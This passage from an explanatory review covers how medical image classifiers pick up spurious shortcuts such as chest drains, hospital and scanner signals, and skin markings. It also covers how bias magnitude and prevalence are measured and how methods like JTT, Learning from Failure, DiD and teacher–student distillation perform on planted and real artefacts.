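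Other kinds of severity could also contribute to the gap. Patients with drains may have more illnesses or more equipment attached to them, and a network could use signs of either. The evidence supports drains as the main cause of the gap, but its size doesn't measure exactly how much the network relies on them.

### Drains and the gap between men and women

Earlier work found that chest X-ray networks perform differently on men and women, even when the training data contains equal numbers of both. Researchers looked for a biological cause and rejected one candidate, breast tissue obscuring the lungs. Olesen and colleagues instead used an algorithm to group the images by the network's internal representation, then checked what distinguished the groups on which the network performed best and worst. For pneumothorax, the clearest difference was the share of images with drains.

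That share also differs by sex, but not in the same way in both collections:

| | Men with drains | Women with drains |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

(The NIH figures are far below the 80% from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and Olesen and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about the drain labels.)

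In CheXpert, men without pneumothorax are more likely than women to have a drain. A network that treats drains as evidence of pneumothorax should therefore raise more false alarms in men. Olesen and colleagues tested this by measuring AUROC for each sex on two test sets, one with the natural distribution of drains and one in which men and women had drains equally often. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on the natural test set (p < 0.001) but not on the balanced one (p > 0.1).

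Only the test images changed between the two measurements, so the network relied on drains just as much in both. The result explains where the gap came from but does not fix the network. A p-value above 0.1 also doesn't show that the remaining gap is zero. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used test sets in which no negative image had a drain and either all or none of the pneumothorax cases did. They found higher AUROCs for women, which a difference in how often men and women have drains can't explain. Olesen and colleagues think drains explain most of the gap, but they mention differences in accompanying illnesses as another possible cause.

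A group's worse results can therefore come from a feature other than the one that defines the group. A debiasing method that adjusts for sex would treat sex as the spurious feature and could leave the drain shortcut in place.

### Hospitals, wards and machines

X-rays from different hospitals look different, and the hospitals also treat different patients:

> hospital → share of patients with the disease
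>
> hospital → appearance of the X-ray

Here the hospital is a confounder in the strict sense, because it is a common cause of the image's appearance and the label. No single object in the image corresponds to the hospital, but the network can identify it from a combination of text markers, image processing and anything else that varies between sites.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The pneumonia networks could therefore have used features of the images that identify the hospital almost perfectly.

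The table gives their AUROC on each test set. The last row is for a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Within a single hospital, this rule performs at chance.

| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | – | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | – | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
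| Hospital only, no image | 0.861 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but it was hardly better than the Mount Sinai network at Mount Sinai and slightly worse than the NIH network at the NIH. The pooled score is misleading because most of it came from comparisons between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other, which no doctor has to make. Pooling the training data may still have helped at Indiana, where this network had the highest score (0.815), but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

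Zech and colleagues then checked whether the difference in pneumonia rates was enough to cause this. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network performed consistently on the Indiana data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the pooled score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The actual difference between the hospitals was even larger, about 28 to 1.

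Some of that natural difference may not reflect disease. Software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, using a different system for each, while people labelled the Indiana images by hand. The patients also differed, with an average age of 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the factors behind the hospital signal.

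The problem can also occur inside one hospital. Portable X-ray machines go to patients who are too ill to walk to the radiology department:

> severity of illness → portable machine or ward → appearance of the X-ray
>
> severity of illness → chance of the disease

At Mount Sinai, about 80% of the images with a recorded machine type were portable. Zech and colleagues found that networks could also recognise the department from the image. A hospital that balances its data by site can therefore still have this correlation.

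Cables for heart monitoring are probably a confounder too. Olesen and colleagues suspected them when they repeated their analysis for atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to inflate. They labelled 100 images from each of the groups with the best and worst results. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among images with atelectasis the pattern reversed, to 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. The cables don't treat atelectasis, so the most likely link is that monitored patients are more often ill enough to develop it. Olesen and colleagues labelled the cables themselves, without radiological training, and did not test this shortcut as thoroughly as the one for drains.

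Researchers can accidentally create an extreme version of the hospital problem when they assemble a dataset. Murali and colleagues recreated one such case, in which the COVID-19 images came from an online repository and all the images without COVID-19 came from NIH-CXR14, so the source predicted the label perfectly. The parts of the images that most influenced the network's early layers were outside the lungs, where the disease does not normally appear and radiologists do not usually look.

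### Ink marks, rulers and the doctor's suspicion

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin to mark a lesion or put a ruler beside it to show its size. They are more likely to do this when a lesion worries them:

> suspicious appearance → doctor marks or measures the lesion → ink or ruler in the photograph

The mark records a medical opinion. That opinion may rest partly on information that isn't in the photograph, such as how the lesion feels, so the mark can improve predictions on the training data. But a network meant to help doctors decide which lesions are suspicious should not rely on a judgment they have already made, and one that does will make mistakes if a clinic also marks harmless moles.

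Winkler and colleagues showed in 2019 that surgical markings can change a network's output. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022), which reused the images, reports that the test set had 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, and that each appeared once with markings and once without. AUROC and specificity (the share of benign lesions that the network correctly calls benign) both fell when markings were present. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* likewise reports that the network changed its classification of several benign moles to melanoma when there were marks next to them.

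Because each lesion served as its own comparison, differences in severity can't explain the result. This is an advantage over the drain studies, which compare different patients. The test doesn't show how strongly ink correlated with melanoma in the training data, which is proprietary. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei could not reproduce the bias exactly, so they strengthened the correlation in public data from the ISIC archive, a large collection of skin lesion images. They removed images of benign lesions with markings and duplicated images of malignant lesions with markings. Because they amplified the correlation, their version can't be used to estimate how much harm ink does at its natural frequency.

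In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching atlas by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. All seven had only modest natural correlations with malignancy.

The networks could recognise the artefacts, however. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate detector for each one, and on ISIC the AUROCs ranged from 0.85 for gel bubbles to 0.98 for rulers and patches. When the researchers covered 90% of the pixels in every image, the detectors still scored between 0.71 and 0.98. The detectors did less well on the atlas, where the AUROC for rulers fell from 0.98 to 0.70, so a detector trained on one collection may label another poorly.

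Other experiments suggested that networks were using something other than the lesion. When a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the image, a network still reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 for full images. No single weakly correlated artefact seems likely to explain that result.

Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that many weak cues add up. For example, if seven cues were independent given the diagnosis and each changed the odds of malignancy by a factor of only 1.5, all seven pointing the same way would change the odds by a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17. Few images would have all seven in agreement, but several together could still be informative. Predicting malignancy from the seven labels alone would give a better idea of how much they contribute. The other explanation, which Bissoto and colleagues consider more likely,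 is that the real confounders are subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

### Cues that people cannot see

SpurBreast, Won et al.'s collection of breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer, includes a cue of this kind. Won et al. cut the three-dimensional scans into flat slices, and the task is to tell slices with a tumour from those without. They investigated over 100 recorded features, including patient characteristics and scanner settings.

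For each feature, they made the correlation perfect in the training and validation images. In the ethnicity version, for example, all the slices with tumours came from Caucasian patients and all the others from Asian patients. The test images came from randomly chosen patients. Results for ResNet-50 were:

| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (6,490 training images) | 71% | 77% |
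| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52% |
| Image flipped vertically | 100% | 52% |

The correlation's effect ranged from almost none to total failure. The scanner was evidently much easier for the network to recognise than the type of surgery. Won et al. repeated the scanner and flip experiments ten times with different patients, and test accuracy stayed near 50% each time.

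The scanner result supports the second explanation from Bissoto and colleagues. Won et al. show example images from the weaker and stronger magnets and say that people can't tell them apart, yet the network separated them almost perfectly. A person checking the images for rulers and drains would not have found this cue. Scanner settings are at least available in hospital records, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always follow the information most readily available to developers.

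SpurBreast has real images and mostly real features, but its correlations are artificial. Every patient in the collection has cancer, and most contribute slices both with and without a tumour, so in the full collection the scanner would be a poor predictor of whether a slice contains one. The researchers created the correlation by discarding slices that broke the pattern. The vertical flip is a planted feature, added by editing the images. The dataset is good evidence of which features a network can exploit, but weak evidence of how often such correlations occur in hospitals.

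### Sex, age and the cost of removal

Sex and age differ from ink and drains because they can change the actual risk of disease:

> age or sex → risk of the disease
>
> age or sex → appearance of the image

In the X-rays that Li and colleagues used to test for an enlarged heart, patients with the condition were 61 years old on average and those without it were 52. A network that gives older patients a somewhat higher probability of having the condition may be using a correlation that holds in most hospitals. If so, the correlation isn't spurious.

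An invented example shows how removing information about age would make predictions less accurate. Suppose a disease affects 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, with equal numbers of both, and a certain finding in the image multiplies the odds of disease by 10 at any age. An older patient with the finding then has a 53% chance of having the disease, and a younger one has a 17% chance. A network without information about age has to use the average risk of 6%, so it gives both patients a 39% chance, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one.

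Sex and age can also correlate with a label for reasons that don't carry over to other data, such as which patients a hospital happened to scan or, as in CheXpert, how often men and women without pneumothorax have drains. The image alone doesn't show which kind of correlation a network has learned. Deciding which part of the correlation to keep requires medical knowledge.

Some debiasing methods can remove too much even when the confounder is a chest drain, which seems a simpler case because a doctor doesn't need a network to point out a treated pneumothorax. Adversarial training, for example, penalises any trace of the drain in the network's internal representation. In the X-rays from Li and colleagues, 74% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 11% of the others. Someone who knew only the correct diagnosis could therefore guess whether a patient had a drain with 81% accuracy,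 compared with 58% for always answering "no drain". A representation that contains the diagnosis will always contain some information about the drain, so the network would have to discard part of the diagnosis to remove all of that information. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the data first or by requiring independence only among patients with the same diagnosis.

Erasing part of the image can also hurt performance. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, AUROC on ISIC fell from 0.863 to 0.815. This drop would be welcome if it came only from losing a shortcut. But AUROC fell slightly more, from 0.835 to 0.771, when networks trained on ISIC were tested on the atlas. Shortcuts specific to ISIC should be of little use there, which suggests that the background contained other useful information.

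The atlas has no hand-drawn outlines, so Bissoto and colleagues had to use outlines from another network, which may explain part of that drop. The two collections may also share some shortcuts. But the skin around a lesion can help with the diagnosis too. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* lists the small amount of surrounding skin in its photographs as a limitation, because it made sun damage and other pigmented lesions hard to assess.

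## How strong and how common are real spurious correlations compared with planted ones?

Every image in Waterbirds contains the planted feature, but most chest X-rays don't show a drain. A 2024 paper introducing RDBench, a framework for testing debiasing methods, argued that existing benchmarks represent real data poorly because of differences like this. Even a benchmark made of real photographs has this problem if its mix of labels and features is unrealistic. The paper proposed measuring separately how strongly a feature value predicts the label and how many images carry such a value.

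### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

Bias magnitude describes one value of a feature, such as "drain" or "no drain". It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the label's overall distribution and its distribution among images with that value. For a feature value a, the sum over all labels y is:

magnitude(a) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / P(y | a)]

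The result is zero if knowing a doesn't change the probability of any label, and infinite if a never occurs with one of the labels. Bias prevalence is the share of images whose feature value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

Take an invented set of 10,000 X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
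| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A drain is a stronger cue than the absence of one, even though the absence has the higher conditional probability. Pneumothorax appears in 66.7% of the X-rays with a drain, compared with 5% of all the X-rays. Of the X-rays without a drain, 96.9% show no pneumothorax, but so do 95% of all the X-rays. Conditional probability alone is misleading here because the classes are so unequal.

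KL divergence takes the starting point into account:

> Drain: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.667) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.333) ≈ 0.87
>
> No drain: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.031) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.969) ≈ 0.005

At a threshold of 0.1, only "drain" counts as biased, so the bias prevalence is 300/10,000 = 0.03. The 200 X-rays with both a drain and pneumothorax are aligned, the 100 with a drain but no pneumothorax are conflicting, and the other 9,700 are neutral.

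A model that relies on a spurious feature can still fail on neutral images. For example, a model that relies on drains would miss the 300 patients with pneumothorax but no drain. Their images would be conflicting in the usual four-group table, but they are neutral under the RDBench definition because the absence of a drain is such weak evidence about the label.

In a balanced set of two-colour digits with 95% alignment, each colour has a magnitude of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83, so every image carries a biased value and the bias prevalence is 1. The drain and the colours are about equally strong cues, but the bias prevalence is more than 30 times higher for the colours.

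### Why both values are rarely biased at once

The RDBench researchers measured a bias prevalence of 0.08 in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of records about American criminal defendants, compared with 1 in existing benchmarks. They also plotted the link between race and income in census data and between age and creditworthiness in German credit data, and neither looked like the benchmarks. However, one natural correlation in CelebA, with heavy makeup as the label and gender as the spurious feature, did have a distribution like a planted one.

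They gave a mathematical reason for the difference in two propositions, which cover the case of two labels and two feature values. The first is that both values can be strongly biased only if the feature is about as common as the label it goes with. Let d be the share of images with the disease and s the share with the feature. The proof measures bias by how much each value raises the probability of its matching label:

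> ρ₊ = P(disease | feature) − d, which is at most 1 − d
>
> ρ₋ = P(no disease | no feature) − (1 − d), which is at most d

These two quantities are linked by ρ₋ = ρ₊ · s/(1 − s), because any extra disease cases among the images with the feature must be missing from the images without it. If both are to reach at least a fraction θ of their maximum, s has to satisfy:

θd / (1 − d + θd) ≤ s ≤ d / (d + θ(1 − d))

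For a disease in 5% of images, a feature can reach half of both maximums only if it appears in 2.6% to 9.5% of images. Reaching 90% of both narrows the range to 4.5% to 5.5%. At θ = 1, the feature must be exactly as common as the disease, because otherwise it would misidentify some cases or non-cases.

Matching shares are not sufficient, though. The second proposition is that if the disease and the feature are equally common but both rare, the KL magnitude of the feature's absence approaches zero. The table shows this for correlations that all reach 90% of the maximum:

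| Share with the disease, and share with the feature | Magnitude, feature present | Magnitude, feature absent | Bias prevalence at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.54 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row is the 95%-aligned digit set. Waterbirds also satisfies both conditions well enough to have a bias prevalence of 1. Of its training images, 23% show waterbirds and 26% have water backgrounds, which gives magnitudes of 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land.

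The propositions explain why a bias prevalence of 1 requires special conditions, but not how often real data meets them. Researchers can also create these conditions by accident. Many medical studies balance sick and healthy patients before training, so the disease is no longer rare enough to keep the bias prevalence low. For example, if 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain and 75% of an equal number of other cases have none, both values (drain and no drain) have a magnitude of 0.14. At a threshold of 0.1, the bias prevalence is then 1, the same as for coloured digits, even though the drains are real and not planted.

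### Why some methods need a common cue

The difference in prevalence matters most for methods that train a deliberately biased helper model, such as Learning from Failure and JTT, and use its mistakes to find the conflicting images. The RDBench researchers argue that this works only if aligned images make up most of the training data and the spurious feature is easy to learn.

If most images are neutral, the helper can't use the spurious feature to classify them, so it has to learn the real feature to reduce its loss. It then gets these images right, and the method gives them little weight. Learning from Failure weights each image by the helper's share of the combined loss. Suppose the main network has a loss of 0.4 on each of two images. A conflicting image on which the helper's loss is 3.6 gets a weight of 0.9, while a neutral image on which its loss is 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2. The main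 network therefore learns little from the neutral images, even though they show the real feature without a misleading cue.

The proposed fix, Debias in Destruction (DiD), changes only the helper's training data. It destroys the feature the label is supposed to depend on, so the helper has little to learn from except the spurious feature. For objects and digits, DiD cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which breaks up the shape but keeps colour and texture. For hair colour in CelebA, it converts the image to greyscale, and for text, it shuffles the words. The main network still trains on the intact data. DiD requires knowing what the real feature looks like, but not what the spurious feature is.

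### What the tests found

The researchers tested several methods on digits with coloured backgrounds and on small photographs with visual corruptions, each with ten classes. They varied how many of the ten colours or corruptions they tied to a class, and how closely. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data, with Learning from Failure abbreviated to LfF:

| Training correlation | Digits: ERM | Digits: LfF | Digits: LfF with DiD | Photos: ERM | Photos: LfF | Photos: LfF with DiD |
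|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten values, 98% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| One value, 98% | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% | 65.1% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| All ten values, 50% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

Learning from Failure beat ERM only in the first row, which is the kind of test its developers used. In the last row there was no correlation to correct, but the method still lowered the score on the digits by 24 points.

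Three other helper-model methods showed the same pattern. On the digits with one biased colour, Learning from Failure reduced accuracy on neutral images from 90.3% to 63.7%, and DiD raised it to 89.0%. During training, neutral images had low weights without DiD and higher weights with it, which supports the researchers' explanation for the second row.

It can't fully explain the third row, because that dataset has no neutral images under the researchers' classification. Each value there has a magnitude of about 0.37, and they set the threshold to zero, so every image counts as aligned or conflicting. More likely, the cue was too weak to keep the helper from learning the real feature. The low prevalence in the second row also depends on the threshold. If all colours are equally common, the tied colour has a magnitude of 3.20, but each of the other nine colours still has a magnitude of 0.29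 because it almost rules out one digit. At the threshold of 0.1 used for the drains, the prevalence would be 1 in both rows.

On the digits, Learning from Failure scored between 63% and 70% in all four rows, while ERM ranged from 53% to 94%. The method therefore looks useful in the first row mainly because ERM does so badly there. Its scores varied more on the photographs, but ERM is again far ahead when the correlation is weak or rare.

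DiD mostly undoes the harm done by the method it is added to. In the last three rows, none of the four methods scored higher than ERM on either the digits or the photographs, even with DiD. When one colour was biased, Learning from Failure with DiD did do better than ERM on the conflicting images, with 90.5% against 85.2%. On the photographs, ERM was slightly better on the conflicting images too.

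The repair also depended on the size of the patches that DiD shuffled. On the photographs with one biased corruption, Learning from Failure scored 54.2% without DiD and 63.1% with DiD at patch size 8. With patches of size 2, 4 or 16, it scored between 53.7% and 55.4%. It scored at most 55.8% when DiD instead shuffled individual pixels or covered the centre of the image.

The researchers also added DiD to JTT on three datasets where nobody had planted the correlation. Worst-group accuracy was:

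| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

Helper models did better here than their results on the low-prevalence digits would suggest, since JTT without DiD beat ERM on two of the three datasets. On MultiNLI, JTT did worse than ERM even with DiD. Group DRO did best on all three, but it used the group labels.

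None of these datasets is medical, and DiD would be harder to apply to chest X-rays. A pneumothorax often appears as a thin line at the edge of the lung, and a drain is also thin, so shuffling patches would probably break up both. DiD might work better for a scanner's noise pattern, which would remain within each patch.

### What clinical counts show

COCO and COMPAS are not clinical either, and the drain example above is invented, so the claim that real biases have low prevalence needs checking against medical data. Calculating both measures requires knowing how often a feature appears in patients with the disease and in patients without it. For drains, the figure for patients without the disease is usually missing. For example, the manual drain annotations for NIH-CXR14 cover 3,709 images, all of which show pneumothorax.

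Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, filled this gap with automatic labels from a network that had learned from those annotations. Their counts for the test set are:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,692 | 973 |
| No pneumothorax | 10,494 | 12,437 |

The bias magnitudes are 0.005 for "drain" and 0.007 for "no drain", so the bias prevalence is zero at a threshold of 0.1. If these figures are taken at face value, drains, the best-known shortcut in chest X-rays, would barely count as a bias.

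The labels are probably wrong, however. According to these counts, 46% of patients without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of women and 23% of men in CheXpert. The network that produced the labels was trained only on patients with pneumothorax, so it may have wrongly detected drains in many of the others. It also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a drain in three that were labelled as having none.

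The result is very sensitive to such errors. Keeping the pneumothorax counts fixed and changing only the share of other patients with a drain gives:

| Patients without pneumothorax who have a drain | Magnitude, drain | Magnitude, no drain | Bias prevalence at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (as labelled) | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The last row resembles the invented example, with a strong cue in a small share of images. The counts are for the test images, 10.4% of which show pneumothorax, compared with 3.1% of the training images. A network learns its shortcuts from the training images, but this study has no drain labels for them.

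Scanner type is easier to count because hospitals record it. Pedersen and colleagues also used PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two makes of machine. In the training data, 219 of 34,439 images from the Philips machines show pneumothorax, compared with 29 of 34,683 from the other make. The rate is 7.6 times higher on the Philips machines, yet the magnitudes are only 0.0007 and 0.0025. (The same machines carry almost no information about an enlarged heart, which appears in 9.3% and 8.7% of the images.)

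The scanner can still be a useful shortcut despite these tiny magnitudes. A rule that ranks Philips images above all others would reach an AUROC of 0.69 for pneumothorax on this data. In the invented example, a rule that ranks X-rays with drains above the rest would also reach 0.69, even though "drain" has a magnitude of 0.87. Unlike AUROC, magnitude depends heavily on how common the disease is, so a low magnitude for a rare disease is weak evidence that the feature wouldn't help a network.

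Other clinical data has a high bias prevalence. Zech and colleagues reported pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If the hospitals contribute images in the ratio used to test whether a network could recognise them (8,388 to 22,062), the magnitudes are 0.15 and 0.13. Every image comes from one of the two hospitals, so the bias prevalence is 1. But neither magnitude is far above the threshold, and with a threshold of 0.2 the prevalence would be zero.

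Drains can also reach a prevalence of 1. In the X-rays that Li, Dapamede and colleagues used to test foundation models, about half the patients had pneumothorax, and 74% of those had a drain, compared with 11% of the others. This gives magnitudes of about 0.40 for "drain" and 0.18 for "no drain". This share of pneumothorax is much higher than in most hospitals, but it is common in research datasets.

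Low prevalence is therefore likely when a visible object, such as a drain, goes with a rare disease. But not all cues in clinical images are rare, since every image has a hospital and a scanner, and either can be strongly correlated with the label when researchers pool data from different places. Correlations can also be weak, as with the seven skin artefacts that Bissoto and colleagues labelled. A planted test with 95% alignment and balanced classes resembles the pooled hospital data in prevalence, though its cue is much stronger. It is a poor model for drains in a collection where few patients have pneumothorax.

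## Can an artefact planted in a medical image stand in for a real one?

Researchers can plant artefacts in X-rays or skin images as well as in pictures of digits or birds. The disease is then real and only the misleading cue is artificial, but researchers still control how strong and how common the cue is. Such tests could replace the slow work of labelling real drains and rulers, provided that networks and mitigation methods respond to planted and real artefacts in the same way.

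### Noise and squares in X-rays and skin images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted three artefacts in chest X-rays from CheXpert and skin lesion images from ISIC:

- random noise with values between 0 and 0.15 in every pixel, to imitate the effect of a scanner or imaging protocol
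- a small square in a fixed place, to imitate a hospital tag or a treatment device
- a small square in a place that varies between images

The training sets were small, with 2,914 X-rays for detecting pneumothorax and 1,120 skin images for detecting malignant lesions. Alignment in the training data ranged from 75% to 100%. In the validation and test data, the artefact was equally common in both classes.

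Boland and colleagues also proposed a mitigation method that uses two networks. A "teacher" learns from a small set of images without the artefact, usually 20% of the training data. A "student" learns from the remaining images, which contain the planted correlation. Small classifiers, called probes, predict the diagnosis from the intermediate layers of both networks, and the student's loss grows when its probes disagree with the teacher's:

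> loss = ordinary classification loss + Σ αᵢ · D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the student's prediction at layer i, qᵢ is the teacher's, D_KL is the KL divergence between them, and αᵢ is the weight given to that layer.

The table shows the gap in sensitivity between aligned and conflicting images at 95% alignment. A gap of 1 means the network detects every diseased case in which the artefact points to the right label and none in which it points to the wrong one. CutMix, one of the methods compared, replaces part of each training image with a patch from another.

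| Method | X-rays: noise | X-rays: fixed square | X-rays: random square | Skin: noise | Skin: fixed square | Skin: random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on images without the artefact | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
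| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Student with teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Among the networks trained on images with the planted artefact, the student had the smallest gap in every column, but it was also the only one guided by images without the artefact. Its advantage was smaller when the correlation was weaker. At 75% alignment, Group DRO and the student both had a gap of 0.06 for random squares on skin images.

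CutMix greatly reduced reliance on planted squares but did nothing useful against planted noise, probably because a new patch can cover a square, whereas noise remains visible in the rest of the image. Whether a researcher would recommend CutMix could therefore depend on which artefact they planted. For the same reason, whether planted artefacts resemble real ones has to be judged for a specific planted artefact and a specific real one.

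The artefacts also differed in how much they kept the network from learning about the disease. Boland and colleagues trained networks by ERM at 100% alignment, then tested them on X-rays without planted artefacts. The network trained with noise had an AUROC of 0.49, which is chance, compared with 0.60 for fixed squares and 0.70 for random ones. A network trained without artefacts scored 0.75. Even though the random square predicted the training label perfectly, the network trained with it still learned most of what the one trained without artefacts learned about pneumothorax.

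### Unintended effects of planting

Noise can affect a network's predictions even when the network has not learned to use it as a shortcut. On skin images, the network trained without noise still had a sensitivity gap of 0.41 when noise was added at test time. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise destroys texture that the network needs.

At 75% alignment, ERM's gap for noise on skin images was 0.25, smaller than the clean network's. Training on noisy images probably made the network more tolerant of noise, so the smaller gap doesn't show that training on a spurious correlation made it less biased. The gap reflects both reliance on a shortcut and the effect of damage to the image, and a method can reduce it by becoming more tolerant of noise.

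Planting an artefact also leaves any existing shortcuts in the images. Boland and colleagues call X-rays clean if they have no added noise or squares. These X-rays come from CheXpert, where about half the pneumothorax cases have a chest drain. If the teacher learned to detect drains, it could pass this on to the student, and the planted test would not reveal it. The student also did well on X-rays from another hospital, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.76, but detecting drains would probably help there too.

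To use the method on real shortcuts, someone has to assemble clean images for the teacher. The set can be small, since a teacher with only 56 skin images still substantially reduced the student's bias. However, the student's results became noticeably worse when 5% of the teacher's diseased X-rays carried noise or a fixed square. Random squares did not have this effect even at 15%. Boland and colleagues advise removing the most obvious artefacts first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos, but an artefact that is obvious to a person may not be easy for a network to learn.

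Boland and colleagues also tried a less obvious cue, using SimBA, a collection of simulated brain scans. The spurious feature was a slight deformation of the brain, with 65% alignment in the training, validation and test data. The student had a smaller sensitivity gap than ERM, but a larger one than a network trained without the deformation. This is a harder test than a square, but researchers still decided which brains to deform. They call for tests on real shortcuts next.

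### Digits, X-rays and retinal scans at the same alignment

Müller and Berens compared mitigation methods on three sets of images, one of them with a real feature:

| Images | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Digits from Morpho-MNIST | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays from CheXpert | Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs | Patient sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen, which are deposits under the retina | A frequency filter |

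They planted the filter to imitate noise from the imaging process. Any image can be broken down into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine detail. The filter weakens a narrow band of frequencies around 55% of the maximum, which makes detail of a particular size fainter across the whole scan. Because it has no fixed position, it is more like Boland and colleagues' noise than their squares.

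Müller and Berens discarded images so that, in all three training sets, 95% of the images were aligned and each label and feature value made up about half of the data. For the retinal scans, they created the correlation with the filter, then discarded images to balance the classes. Patient sex is a real attribute, but discarding X-rays amplified its correlation with pleural effusion, as neither sex accounts for 95% of effusions in the original data.

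Each network compressed an image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (or digit class) and two for predicting the spurious feature. Even the ERM baseline learned both tasks, so it differs slightly from ordinary training. Adversarial training used a single representation for both tasks. The networks for X-rays and retinal scans started from random weights, so pretraining could not help them as it does on Waterbirds.

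The original test sets had the distribution supplied with each dataset, and the original retinal scans had no filter. Müller and Berens also tested on balanced sets and on inverted sets with 5% alignment. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for ERM and for distance correlation with rebalancing, the combination that did best overall:

| Test set | Digits: ERM | Digits: combined | X-rays: ERM | X-rays: combined | Retina: ERM | Retina: combined |
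|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 99 | 79 | 88 | 99 | 99 |
| Balanced | 95 | 98 | 79 | 88 | 92 | 99 |
| Inverted | 88 | 98 | 46 | 85 | 74 | 98 |

The X-ray scores were the same on the original and balanced sets, as they would be if sex and effusion were almost uncorrelated in the original data. ERM scored only 79 on the original set, which shows that training on an exaggerated correlation can hurt performance even when the test data has little or no correlation.

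The network had learned something about effusion but gave sex too much weight. Its AUROC on the inverted set was 46, whereas a network that used only sex would have scored 5. Müller and Berens also examined the two numbers that were supposed to encode effusion. On balanced data, a simple classifier could predict sex from them with 85% accuracy, but effusion with only 68%.

### The result for adversarial training

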